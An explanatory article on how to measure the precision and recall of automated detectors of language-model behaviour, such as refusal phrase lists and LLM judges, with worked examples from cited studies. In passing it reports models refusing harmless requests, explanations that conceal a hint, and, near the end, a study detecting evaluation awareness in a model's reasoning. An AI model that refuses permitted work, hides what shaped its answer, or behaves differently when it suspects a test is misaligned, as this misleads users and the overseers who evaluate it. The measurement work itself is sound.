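# Precision and recall in automated detectors of language model behaviour, and how to read a rate of zero

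## Precision, recall and the rate a detector reports

In research on language models, a detector is a procedure that marks each model output as showing or not showing some behaviour, such as a refusal, an apology, an admission that the model used a hint, or a second look at a calculation. Researchers usually want to know how common the behaviour is across thousands of outputs, which few of them have time to read. So they write a fixed rule, run it on every output, and report the share that the rule marked, called the flagged rate. The prevalence is the share of outputs that really show the behaviour. The two rates can differ greatly, because a rule can mark outputs that do not show the behaviour and miss outputs that do.

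### A rule made of three phrases

Many such rules have been written to detect refusals, and some are very short. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied what happens to refusals in bias audits of chat models, and first had to find the refusals among the responses of three small open models. Their lexicon, the list of words, phrases or patterns that a rule searches for, had three entries: "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able". A response counted as a refusal if it contained any of the three or was shorter than 50 characters. The rule marked 67 of 360 responses about everyday social situations as refusals. The length test added no responses to those the phrases caught.

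A detector needs a rule for where to look in a response as well as a list of phrases. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, converted each response to lowercase, removed leading whitespace, and counted a refusal only if the response began with one of about twenty strings, including "i cannot", "i apologize" and "it is not ethical". This rule would not count a long, helpful answer as a refusal because "I cannot stress this enough" appeared in its fourth paragraph, whereas the three-phrase rule would.

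The most obvious reason for using fixed rules is cost. The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that labels each output in place of a human or a fixed rule, and every label requires a call to the model. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which applied coded rules to records of company founders, the bill for model calls was the same for 1,000 records as for 100,000. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, instead had a judge label all 4.23 million examples in OpenOrca, a public collection of requests and answers for training models. They labelled each example five times, which took 21 million classifications and 15 billion tokens of text. They describe phrase matching as the default tool at that scale. Some experiments also need many repeated counts. To learn which layers of a model strengthen or weaken refusal, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in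 *SLDR*, scaled each layer's weights up and down by two amounts, making four altered models per layer, and counted each model's refusals with a list of six keywords.

Rules are also repeatable, and anyone can inspect them. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a test of models on cancer treatment decisions, used deterministic scoring because a second run gives bit-identical verdicts and each verdict can be traced to a particular field or threshold. Judges are less consistent. When Glass and Miron ran their judge five times, between 52% and 60% of the rows flagged in any one pass did not get the same label in all five. A judge model might also refuse to answer when the material looks harmful, which is partly why Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose string matching followed by human review in *Think Before Refusal*.

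A rule for detecting a behaviour can take little computing power, give repeatable results and be open to inspection, yet still be wrong. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency and found that LLM judges were the most effective way to detect refusals in two of them, though the judges needed more computing power. They advise organisations to "evaluate the evaluator" whatever the method, ideally against human labels.

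### The four outcomes

Researchers evaluate a detector by having people label a set of outputs and comparing those labels with the detector's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Its detector was a set of regular expressions, search patterns that allow for variants ("I can't help", "I can't assist"). To evaluate it, three authors labelled 200 responses and settled disagreements by majority vote. The detector flagged 50% of the responses as refusals, while the human labels put the figure at 35%. The detector and the human labels agreed on 80% of the responses.

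Those percentages are enough to work out the full count. The detector flagged 100 responses, 70 responses were real refusals, and there were 40 disagreements. Wrong flags must outnumber missed refusals by 30 (100 minus 70), and the two add up to 40, so there were 35 wrong flags and 5 missed refusals.

| | Detector flags the output | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output shows the behaviour** | True positive (TP): 65 | False negative (FN): 5 |
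| **Output does not show it** | False positive (FP): 35 | True negative (TN): 95 |

This section uses human labels as a substitute for the truth, though experts disagree with one another too. Anglin (2026) notes in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that some researchers may prefer to speak only of agreement between human and machine. Five ratios can be calculated from the four cells, where N is the number of outputs.

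| Quantity | Formula | In the 200 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | (TP + FP) / N | 0.50 |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / N | 0.35 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.65 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.93 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.73 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that show the behaviour. Recall is the share of outputs showing the behaviour that the detector flags, and one minus recall is the missed fraction, here 5 in 70. Precision and recall have the same numerator but different denominators. Precision is easier to measure because anyone can collect the flagged outputs with one command, whereas recall requires a list of all the real cases, which nobody has. Specificity is the share of outputs without the behaviour that the detector leaves unflagged. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide when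 the behaviour is rare, because a detector that flagged nothing would score 98.7% against Glass and Miron's labels.

The five values describe those 200 responses, and it is doubtful that they describe the study as a whole. Over all 2,390 responses the same detector flagged 12.2%. A plain random draw from that set would essentially never come out at 50%, so the 200 must differ from the rest in some way, and precision is very sensitive to such differences. In terms of the other ratios,

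precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)).

Almost any detector looks precise when real cases are common, because its true positives far outnumber its false positives. But if real cases are rare, even a modest false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect outside language models, with a detector that picks out economic announcements from sudden moves in stock-index futures. Official calendars show which announcements really happened. Among the Federal Reserve's scheduled meetings, every candidate was real, so precision was necessarily 1.00. It was 0.91 on the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had a real announcement. On a pool of ordinary business days, with a prevalence of 10.5%, it was 0.18, whereas averaging the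 two higher figures would have predicted 0.955. Precision therefore depends on the pool of outputs as well as the detector, and a figure from one pool should not be applied to another where the behaviour is much rarer.

### From the flagged rate to the prevalence

There are two ways to count the true positives. They are the flagged outputs multiplied by precision, and they are also the real cases multiplied by recall. So

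number flagged × precision = number of real cases × recall.

Dividing both sides by N and then by recall gives

**prevalence = flagged rate × precision / recall.**

For the 200 responses this is 0.50 × 0.65 / 0.93, or 0.35, as it should be. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any detector, provided that all four numbers describe the same set of outputs. If the detector flags nothing, precision is undefined and the identity gives no answer, so a reported rate of zero needs separate treatment. An equivalent correction uses sensitivity and specificity.

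The flagged rate therefore equals the prevalence only when precision equals recall, which happens when wrong flags and misses are equal in number and cancel out. The flagged rate is too high when precision is lower than recall, as it was for Campbell and colleagues' 200 responses, and too low when precision is higher.

Glass and Miron's data show errors in both directions on one corpus. They ran two published phrase lists over OpenOrca and scored them against their judge's labels for noncompliance, which is somewhat broader than refusal and includes any answer that withholds what the user asked for. A thirteen-phrase list from 2023, built for scoring attempts to break a model's safeguards, flagged 0.69% of the rows, with a precision of 12.6% and a recall of 6.3%. The list from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, flagged 3.46%, with a precision of 7.1% and a recall of 15.9%. The flagged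 rates differ by a factor of five, but multiplying each by its list's precision and dividing by its recall gives 1.4% and 1.5%, close to the 1.3% from the judge's labels. The match is not exact because precision and recall here exclude the rows on which the judge's five passes disagreed, while the flagged rates include them. Neither flagged rate is usable by itself, and a reader who had only those two rates could not tell which was too high and which too low.

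Few studies, however, measure recall. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, and someone reads all 200 and finds that 180 are real, a precision of 0.90. Because the recall is unknown, those 180 could be most of the real cases in the 10,000 outputs or only a small fraction of them.

| | If recall is 0.90 | If recall is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 180 |
| False positives | 20 | 20 |
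| False negatives | 20 | 420 |
| True negatives | 9,780 | 9,380 |
| Flagged rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| **Prevalence** | **2.0%** | **6.0%** |

With a recall of 0.90, 200 outputs show the behaviour and the flagged rate happens to equal the true rate. With a recall of 0.30, 600 outputs show it and the flagged rate is a third of the true rate. The flagged rate and the precision are the same in both columns, and the specificity is the same to three decimal places. The two cases differ only in the 9,800 outputs that the detector did not flag, which nobody has read. Since recall cannot exceed 1, the first reading shows only that the prevalence in these 10,000 outputs is at least 1.8%.

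Papers often report the floor as if it were the prevalence. Kashif and colleagues read all 67 responses that their filter had removed, confirmed 63 as refusals, and gave the refusal rate as 63 out of 360, or 17.5%. That is the flagged rate times precision, which equals the prevalence only if recall is 1. They state that they did not estimate recall from a random sample. At a recall of 0.90 the rate would be 19.4%, which would hardly affect their argument, but their data cannot show how large the correction should be. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, who had no human check on their string list, write that true refusal rates might be "marginally higher than reported". "Marginally" is a guess that recall is high, which they did not measure. It also ignores false positives, which inflate the reported rate.

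### What a 95% interval is

Precision and recall nearly always come from a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different figures. Suppose a detector catches 264 of 300 real cases drawn at random, so that its recall in the sample is 0.88. A 95% confidence interval for the recall is a range computed by a method that, over many such samples, would produce ranges containing the true recall about 95% of the time. Reading it as a 95% chance that this particular range contains the true recall is a common fallacy, according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to such misreadings. The 95% figure also holds only if the method's assumptions do, including random sampling, and the interval makes no allowance for mistakes in the human labels.

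The textbook formula, known as the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion in the sample and n is the number of cases. It is unreliable when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1, and detector checks often meet both conditions. At p = 0 or p = 1 its width is zero, even if the sample has only ten cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that even with 100 data points its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For x successes in n cases, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is centred at (x + z²/2) / (n + z²) and extends on either side by z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4). In effect it adds about four imaginary cases, half of them successes, which pulls the estimate towards one half and keeps the width above zero.

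When a detector catches 264 of 300 real cases, a recall of 0.88, the Wald and Wilson formulas give similar intervals. Anglin gives 0.843 to 0.917 for Wald and 0.838 to 0.912 for Wilson. With only 30 real cases and the same recall, the Wilson interval runs from 0.719 to 0.955. The n for recall is the number of real cases in the sample, however many outputs someone had to read to find them. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 300 outputs will contain about six real cases. A detector that caught five of them would have a recall of 0.83, with a Wilson interval from 0.44 to 0.97.

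## Checking precision, and why it says nothing about missed cases

To check precision, someone reads a random sample of the outputs that the detector flagged and reports the share that really show the behaviour. Biswas and Lin (2026) did this in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* for a classifier that detects when chat users' replies ask the assistant for evidence and when they dispute its answer. One coder, working blind, read 200 flagged replies of each kind. Precision was 0.89 for the requests and 0.92 for the disputes. With 200 readings, the Wilson interval for the first figure runs from 0.84 to 0.93, narrow enough for most purposes.

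### Drawing and labelling the sample

A detector with several rules or categories needs a separate sample of hits for each, because their precision can differ widely. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports category precisions from 1.3% to 82.4% for a lexicon of users' hostility towards chatbots. A single random sample of all hits would mostly contain hits from whichever rule fires most, and too few from the others to judge them.

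Separate samples need re-weighting before anyone combines them. Suppose rule A produced 900 flags and rule B produced 100, and a labeller reads 50 from each. If 30 of the A flags and 49 of the B flags are real, the pooled share is 79 out of 100. But rule A supplies nine-tenths of the flags, so the detector's precision is

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.64.

Overall precision is the average of the rules' precisions, each weighted by the rule's share of all flags. Its standard error is approximately the square root of the sum, over the rules, of weight² × p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rule's precision in the sample and n is the number of its flags that someone read. Here that gives an interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.76. Nearly all of its width comes from rule A, so reading more of rule A's flags would narrow it most. An output that matches both rules should count once in the total.

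Labellers should not know which model wrote the output or which phrase triggered the flag, since either could bias their judgement. But they need to see the whole output. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply to a medical question that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then gives advice. A filter that looks for "sorry" marks it as a refusal, and a labeller who saw only the first few words might agree. Cutting the text can also make a detector look worse than it is. Zeng and colleagues stored only the first 600 characters of each message, which hid the matched words in 13% of the sample and lowered the measured precision.

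Changing the labelling rule can change the measured precision. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied whether models notice that a question has no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. Their first detector was a keyword list, and a review assisted by a language model found 4 errors among 751 flagged outputs, a precision of 99.5%. They later decided that an output should not count as abstaining if it gives a concrete answer and then adds an irrelevant caveat. A second review overturned 10 of 37 candidate cases for one model on coding questions, mostly the kind of output that the keyword list had accepted. The 99.5% figure applies to the first labelling rule, so a reader who prefers the second cannot use it.

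It also helps to have a second person label part of the sample. Biswas and Lin had one coder and describe their precision figures as agreement with that coder's decisions.

### An audit of 67 flagged refusals

The refusal audit by Kashif and colleagues followed most of this procedure. In the first dataset, a coder who saw neither the model's name nor the matched phrase confirmed 63 of the 67 flagged responses, a precision of 0.94 (interval 0.85 to 0.98). The phrase opened 54 of the 67 responses, and all 54 were refusals. The four errors were among the other 13, and each was a substantive answer of 495 to 1,353 characters with the phrase in the middle.

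All four errors came from prompts about North Koreans. That mattered because the study compares refusal rates for prompts about North Koreans and prompts about Americans. Only one of the three models, Llama 3.1, really refused anything. Removing the false positives lowered the ratio of its two refusal rates slightly, from 2.25 to 2.15.

Missed refusals had a much larger effect in the second dataset, 360 responses about practical decisions such as housing assistance. In twenty of them, Llama 3.1 had written "I can't assist with that request" with a curly apostrophe. The filter's pattern contained a straight one, so the filter treated these refusals as ordinary answers. All twenty were responses to prompts about North Koreans. Converting the apostrophes to a single form raised the count of refusals from 71 to 91 and the ratio from 1.15 to 1.76. In the first dataset, the same change added one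 flag, which was wrong.

An audit of the first 71 flags would have found no errors. By the authors' count, every flagged response was a refusal, so precision was 1.00, but the rule missed 20 of at least 91 actual refusals. Those misses hid most of the disparity that the study was looking for. Even a more thorough audit of the 71 could not have revealed them, because it would have covered only flagged responses.

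The authors looked for other misses by searching every unflagged response for further refusal phrasings. They found none, and 11 responses with related wording turned out to be substantive answers. This makes a large number of remaining misses unlikely, but such a search finds only the phrasings that someone thought to look for, and it gives no estimate of recall. The two datasets together left about 560 unflagged responses of at most 300 tokens each, which is less text than most studies have, so one person could have read them all and measured recall directly.

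### Why the same effort says little about recall

In the earlier example, a detector flagged 200 of 10,000 outputs, and 180 of those were real cases. Suppose the auditor had read only 100 of the flagged outputs and found 90 real cases. The Wilson interval for precision would run from 0.83 to 0.94, which would more or less settle how precise the detector is.

The auditor now reads 100 outputs drawn at random from the 9,800 that the detector did not flag, and finds no real cases. This sample is used to estimate the elusion rate, the share of unflagged outputs that really show the behaviour. With 0 cases in 100, the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0 to 3.7%. A rate of 3.7% would mean about 360 missed cases among the 9,800, and with 180 true positives, the recall would be 0.33. The recall could therefore still be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

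The interval widens as the unflagged pool grows. If the same 200 flags had come from a million outputs, finding no cases in a sample of 100 unflagged outputs would be compatible with about 37,000 missed cases and a recall of 0.005.

The difference arises because real cases are much more common among flagged outputs than unflagged ones. Nine in ten flagged outputs are real cases, so reading each one helps to estimate precision. If recall is 0.90, the unflagged pool contains 20 real cases among 9,800 outputs, or one in 490, and most samples of 100 would contain none. Recall still depends heavily on this small share because it applies to a very large number of outputs.

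*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) shows how much work this can take. It counts how often a model's explanation names a particular cue, using a detector of five patterns. The detector had 41 hits for the main model, and reading them all showed that 35 were genuine. To look for misses, the study ran three successive screens of the unflagged explanations, starting with a list of 44 terms, and someone read every candidate from each screen. The search found 8 genuine mentions that the detector had missed across 8,464 explanations. It was needed because the paper's argument required an upper limit on how often models mention the cue, and a count corrected only for precision gives a lower limit.

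Biswas and Lin state that sampling the positive cases does not identify recall. So when they multiply the flagged rate of another of their lexicons by assumed values of precision, they call the result the share of detected true positives, not the prevalence.

High precision is not evidence of high recall. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using human labels for every user message in 114 conversations with AI companions. It tested language models as detectors of 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, including depending on the AI for comfort or emotional support. For that behaviour, when the models worked without examples or explicit reasoning, GLM 4.7 had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.15, while Gemma 4 had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.74. Someone who checked only the flagged messages would have picked GLM 4.7, even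 though it missed 85% of the cases.

### What tightening the rules costs

When an audit finds low precision, the natural response is to tighten the rules by deleting the pattern that keeps misfiring, requiring the phrase to come first, or adding exceptions. These changes remove flags and add none, so recall cannot rise, and it stays the same only if every removed flag was false.

In Kashif and colleagues' first dataset, all 54 responses that opened with one of the phrases were refusals, so counting only those would have raised the precision from 0.94 to 1.00. But 9 of the 13 responses with the phrase further in were also refusals. The stricter rule would have removed 4 false positives and missed 9 of the 63 known refusals, or 14%.

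A second check that reviews the first detector's flags has the same limitation. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a tool that catches AI rewrites which present hearsay as fact. It uses a rule-based detector followed by a second check that can lower a verdict but never raise one. According to the tool's documentation, this second check improves precision but cannot raise recall. *FACTWASH* also reports a test in which the second check could raise verdicts. Recall reached 93% on examples written to defeat the tool, but on real labelled text recall did not change, precision fell by 7 points, and all three raised verdicts were wrong. Recovering missed cases is harder than discarding false ones, and success on artificial examples may not carry over to real text.

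The usual way of building a lexicon also improves precision without revealing missed cases. Biswas and Lin started from phrases in the literature, then inspected the matches and revised the patterns. Reading matches exposes false positives, which the author then fixes, but it never turns up an output that contains none of the phrases. After a few rounds, the detector is right nearly every time it fires, but the author has learned nothing about the outputs it doesn't flag.

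Du and Hu's keyword list had a measured precision of 99.5%, but it missed most of the coding answers in which a model abstained by naming the error that the code would raise. When they changed the detector to accept such answers, the number of abstentions it recognised for one model before any experimental intervention rose from 14 to 27.

Tightening the detector's rule can still be the right choice when false positives do more harm than misses, as when someone needs clean examples to study or each flag triggers an expensive review. But when the goal is to report how common a behaviour is, a stricter rule may replace an overcount with an undercount, which is harder to notice.

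### Precision from a test set with a fixed share of positives

Many detectors come with a precision that their developers measured on a labelled test set. The companionship study shows that this figure can be far off when the behaviour is rare, so it does not replace auditing flags from one's own data.

Nguyen and colleagues built their test sets with one real case for every four messages without the behaviour, a prevalence of 20%. They did this because their 14 behaviours differ greatly in frequency, and at natural rates the common ones would have looked easier to detect just because they were common. They warn that the resulting precision should not be taken as an estimate of precision on the full corpus, where the behaviours are much rarer.

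One of the behaviours is parasocial trust, which means treating the AI's advice or judgement as a credible source of personal guidance. On the test sets, Gemma 4 had a precision of 0.765 and a recall of 0.94 without examples or explicit reasoning. With four negatives for each positive, those figures imply a false positive rate of 0.94 × (0.235 / 0.765) / 4, or 7.2%, and a specificity of 0.928. In the table, recall and specificity stay at these values and only the prevalence changes, in a pool of 10,000 messages.

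| Prevalence | Real cases | True positives | False positives | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the test sets) | 2,000 | 1,880 | 576 | 24.6% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 500 | 470 | 684 | 11.5% | 0.41 |
| 1.6% (the full corpus) | 160 | 150 | 708 | 8.6% | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 719 | 7.3% | 0.01 |

The people who labelled the corpus found parasocial trust in 201 of 12,726 user messages, or 1.6%. At that prevalence, more than four in five of the detector's flags would be wrong. The flagged rate is also a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. Between the third and fourth rows, the behaviour becomes sixteen times rarer, but the flagged rate falls only from 8.6% to 7.3%, because almost all the flags in the fourth row are false positives.

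Assuming that specificity is the same in the full corpus as in the tests is probably too harsh on the detector. Half of the negatives in each test set were deliberately difficult messages that showed one of the other 13 behaviours, but only about 8% of the messages without parasocial trust in the full corpus are of that kind. If every false positive in the tests came from the difficult half, the detector would wrongly flag about 150 messages in the corpus and correctly flag about 189, a precision of 0.56. The true precision is probably between 0.18 and 0.56. Narrowing that range would require separate false positive rates for the two kinds of negative.

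A perfect score on a test set can be just as uninformative. One of the Gemma 4 detectors had a precision of 1.00 for exclusivity claims, in which a user treats the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable. The corpus contains only 16 of these. With four negatives for each positive, the five test sets held at most 320 negatives in total. Zero false positives in 320 negatives is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.2%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 150 of the other 12,710 messages and correctly flag at most 16. Its precision in the corpus could therefore be anywhere from below 0.10 to 1.00.

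The simplest remedy is to audit a sample of flags from the corpus whose rate is being reported, and to repeat the audit for a new model or a new set of prompts. Where that is impossible, a reasonable substitute is to calculate precision at several assumed prevalences. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, does this for prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the lower limit of the interval for recall and the upper limit of the interval for the false positive rate. Using the limits matters most when a test produced no false positives, because the point estimate of precision would then be 100% at every prevalence.

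## How word lists and rules miss the behaviour

A fixed rule misses a behaviour if the behaviour doesn't show up in words, if those words don't reach the text the detector reads, or if the lexicon doesn't contain them in the same form. It helps to know which of these happened, because adding phrases to the lexicon can't recover words that someone cut from the file.

### Phrases that nobody listed

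A lexicon gap occurs when the behaviour is expressed in wording that the detector's word lists lack. *FACTWASH*, which studies a tool for catching AI rewrites that present hearsay as fact, traces twelve known misses to their causes. Ten were lexicon gaps, involving wording such as "overheard", "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is". Another was a sentence written to defeat text matching, and the last was an inferred claim that no matching could have caught, so a better matching method would have caught at most one of the twelve.

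The number of phrasings a word list misses depends partly on the behaviour. *FACTWASH* distinguishes closed classes of expression from open ones. Explicit negation is a closed class. English has a small, stable set of negations, such as "not" and "never", so an author can list nearly all of them. Hedging, which marks a claim as uncertain, and attribution, which names whoever made it, are open classes. No list can cover them completely because there is always another way to phrase a hedge or an attribution.

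The author tested the distinction on 105,596 sentences in which other researchers had marked the relevant words. About 58,000 came from biomedical papers, encyclopaedia articles and news, and about 48,000 from political journalism. The author searched one part of the documents for missing terms, then scored the lists on a held-out set, meaning labelled examples that nobody consulted while writing or changing the rules. The author added a term to a list only if it matched at least ten times and at least 60% of the sentences it newly flagged had the right mark.

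| Property | Class | Precision | Recall before adding terms | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Closed | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Conditionals | Closed | 0.61 | No term qualified | 0.67 |
| Hedging | Open | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Attribution | Open | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The negation and attribution lists both have precision near 0.9, but the negation list misses 6% of the marked cases and the attribution list misses 51%. An audit of only the flagged sentences would show almost no difference between them. The search added three terms to the negation list, after which nothing else in the documents met the rule. It also improved the hedging and attribution lists, but they stopped improving while still missing many cases.

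Conditionals fit the scheme less well. They were classed as closed before the test, but their recall was 0.67, almost the same as for hedging, and no further terms qualified. The only improvement came from narrowing terms that produced false matches, such as "subject to", which usually means "susceptible to". This raised precision from 0.55 to 0.61. A closed class therefore does not guarantee high recall, and the evidence for distinguishing open from closed classes comes mostly from the contrast between negation and the two open classes, in one language.

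The 0.94 for negation is also limited to the explicit cues that the annotators marked. A writer can deny something without such a cue, by using "fail to", "lack" or an antonym, so the full set of ways to express denial is again an open class.

Most behaviours that researchers count in model outputs can probably be expressed in too many ways to list. A model can decline a request by apologising, by changing the subject or by recommending a professional. Glass and Miron's list of thirteen phrases caught 6.3% of the noncompliant answers in their corpus, which is about what one would expect if there are far more than thirteen possible wordings.

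A second experiment in *FACTWASH* tried to close the gap by hand. The author wrote 29 test items around hedges and attributions that the lists lacked, then added forty terms to catch them. Recall on those items rose from 25% to 92%. The author afterwards wrote 22 similar items, which were not consulted while adding terms. On these, recall was only two of 14 cases, or 14%. The Wilson interval is wide, from 4% to 40%, but still well below 92%. Three further rounds of searching the annotated documents for terms raised the count to four of 14.

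Both sets consisted of phrasings chosen to escape the lists, so neither measures recall on ordinary text. The figures of 0.66 and 0.49 are better guides to that. The drop from 92% to 14% matters because it shows that testing a lexicon on the examples that inspired it confirms only that the new terms match the phrases they came from. A language model that read the sentences for meaning did better than the lists on both open classes, though it also missed many cases.

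### Spelling, punctuation and word forms

One of the two cases that the extra searching recovered contained the words "sources say". The author had included "said" and "says" in the attribution list but left out "say".

Punctuation can have the same effect. In Kashif and colleagues' audit, curly apostrophes hid more than a fifth of the known refusals in one dataset, even though the filter already contained the phrase. These variants are easier to handle than new phrasings because there are few of them. Converting apostrophes, capital letters and spaces to a standard form before matching fixes the problem for every phrase in the lexicon. But uncorrected variants can badly distort a comparison if the misses all fall in one group, as they did in that audit.

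A missing word form can also produce a false alarm. The *FACTWASH* tool compares a source with its rewrite and raises a flag when the source attributes a claim and the rewrite does not. If the tool fails to recognise an attribution in the rewrite, it raises the flag by mistake. For example, it blocked a sentence containing "german media say" that it would have passed with "says". This problem came to light in a test on 4,800 machine-written summary sentences that human annotators had checked for errors. At first the tool blocked 65% of the sentences that all three annotators considered clean. Adding the missing word forms, and correcting a separate fault that made the tool read a "not" from the neighbouring sentence, reduced this to 37.5%.

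The same reversal affects any detector that looks for the absence of something. If a researcher uses a word list to count explanations that don't mention a hint, every mention the list misses counts as an omission. Low recall for mentions therefore inflates the reported rate of concealment.

### Genres and models with their own wording

A lexicon that works on one kind of text may fail on another because the writers express the same thing differently. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, studied rhetorical self-correction, which language models tend to overuse in some genres. An example is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". The Italian version of the study's detector searched for one frame, "non X, ma Y" ("not X, but Y"). Two annotators labelled 206 passages of about 150 words each, 180 by people and 26 by models, and settled their disagreements.

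| Genre | Real self-corrections | Found by the rule | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Novels | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Academic philosophy | 21 | 11 | 0.52 |
| Reddit posts | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Journalism | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| **All** | **44** | **23** | **0.52** |

In five of the six cases that the rule missed, the speakers marked their corrections with "cioè" ("that is"), "diciamo" ("let's say") or "come potrei dire" ("how could I put it"), none of which fits the frame. Boggia notes that such words recur constantly in speech as fillers, so a rule that included them would also flag a lot of ordinary hesitation.

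Counts as low as seven make these estimates imprecise. The Wilson intervals for speech (0.03 to 0.51) and journalism (0.65 to 1.00) do not overlap, so these two genres probably differ, but the order of the others could easily change with more data. The labels are also uncertain. The annotators initially agreed on only 66% of the candidate cases, because real corrections are hard to tell from plain contrasts.

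Precision was also higher on model text (0.82) than on human text (0.17). Given the totals, that works out to 18 correct flags out of 22 on the model passages and 5 out of 29 on the human ones. The models used the "not X, but Y" frame to correct themselves, while people mostly used the same words to contrast two things.

Boggia used an English version of the rule to compare self-corrections by models and people. It counted 33.5 per 10,000 words in speeches written by models and 14.9 in speeches by people. In informal answers to questions, it counted 1.3 for models and 8.2 for people. The rule undercounts people's self-corrections if they often make them with "I mean" or "or rather", and overcounts them if it counts people's contrasts as corrections. Either error would distort the comparison. Boggia did not separately validate the English rule, so the size of each error is unknown.

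Training can change a model's wording too. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared refusals before and after several kinds of safety training. They used 250 harmless requests from XSTest that look harmful, and counted refusals with a list of phrases such as "i am unable to", "i must decline" and "for safety reasons". For four versions of Gemma-2-9B, they also ran LlamaGuard-3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

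| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Flagged by phrase list | Flagged by LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4% (1 response) | 3.2% (8) |
| Trained on example answers | 36.0% (90) | 0.0% (0) |
| Trained on answers with reasoning | 0.8% (2) | 0.4% (1) |
| Trained on preferred and rejected answers | 31.6% (79) | 0.8% (2) |

The phrase list flagged more responses than the classifier in the three trained versions, but fewer in the base model. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The authors suggest that the list misses the base model's refusals because the model does not reliably use the stock phrases that such training teaches.

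The explanation is plausible, but the 3.2% is weak evidence for it. LlamaGuard-3 is meant to flag harmful content, and a polite refusal of a harmless request is not harmful, so it flagged none of the 90 responses that the list caught in the second row. The authors call it the wrong instrument for counting such refusals. The eight responses it flagged from the base model could therefore be answers with objectionable content, and the true number of refusals could be one, nine or something else.

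The same list flagged 6.0% of responses from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 17.2% from the base version of Qwen3-8B, both higher rates than for Gemma's base model, so some base models do use stock refusals. Someone would have to read the 249 responses that the list left unflagged to find out whether Gemma's base model avoids such refusals.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem defend their list by citing an earlier check, in which string matching on XSTest came close to the judgements of three annotators. That is a good reason to try a phrase list on this test, but the check cannot have covered the models they later trained. Their own results show how much training changes the output, so evidence of recall for one model does not automatically apply to its next version.

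### Words missing from the text that the detector reads

Even a complete word list fails if the words that reveal the behaviour are missing from the saved output. Gemma's third version, for example, consistently writes a block of reasoning before its answer, and in another part of the study the authors had to remove that block before they could match refusal phrases. A rule that checks only the opening of a response would find reasoning there instead of a refusal, and a limit on output length could cut the text off before the answer begins. When one version of a model scores 0.8% and two versions with similar training score above 30%, it is worth reading a few complete outputs before interpreting the gap.

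Length limits have had measurable effects in other studies. Zeng and colleagues stored only the start of each message and so lost some of the matched words, and a length cap caused the misses in *What Would Falsify It?*.

*FACTWASH* reports an extreme case, in which the tool's precision was exactly 0.00 on a public file of 6,383 clinical sentences. The file's publishers had replaced every word with an asterisk, presumably for privacy, but left the annotations in place. The author at first took the score for a real result, and investigated only because it looked too clean. Printing ten sentences would have revealed the problem.

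A word list can also miss a behaviour when it searches a summary of the model's reasoning, because the summary leaves out some of the original words. Some companies show users only a summary, so outside researchers often have nothing else to search. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) were able to examine both the summaries and the full reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8. They asked the model for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. A judge model then scored each piece of reasoning from 1 to 7 for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model thought the prompt was a test.

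The judge found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of the raw texts and 2.6% of the summaries. Weaker signs, such as a remark that the prompt was an attempt at manipulation, appeared in 53% of the raw texts and 29% of the summaries. The raw texts were three to four times longer, so the summaries must have left out most of the material. Betley and colleagues did not have the same reasoning in both forms, and some of the difference could be due to chance or to how the judge handled longer texts. If the two groups are comparable, a detector run only on summaries could have found at most about half of the clear cases, however good its word list.

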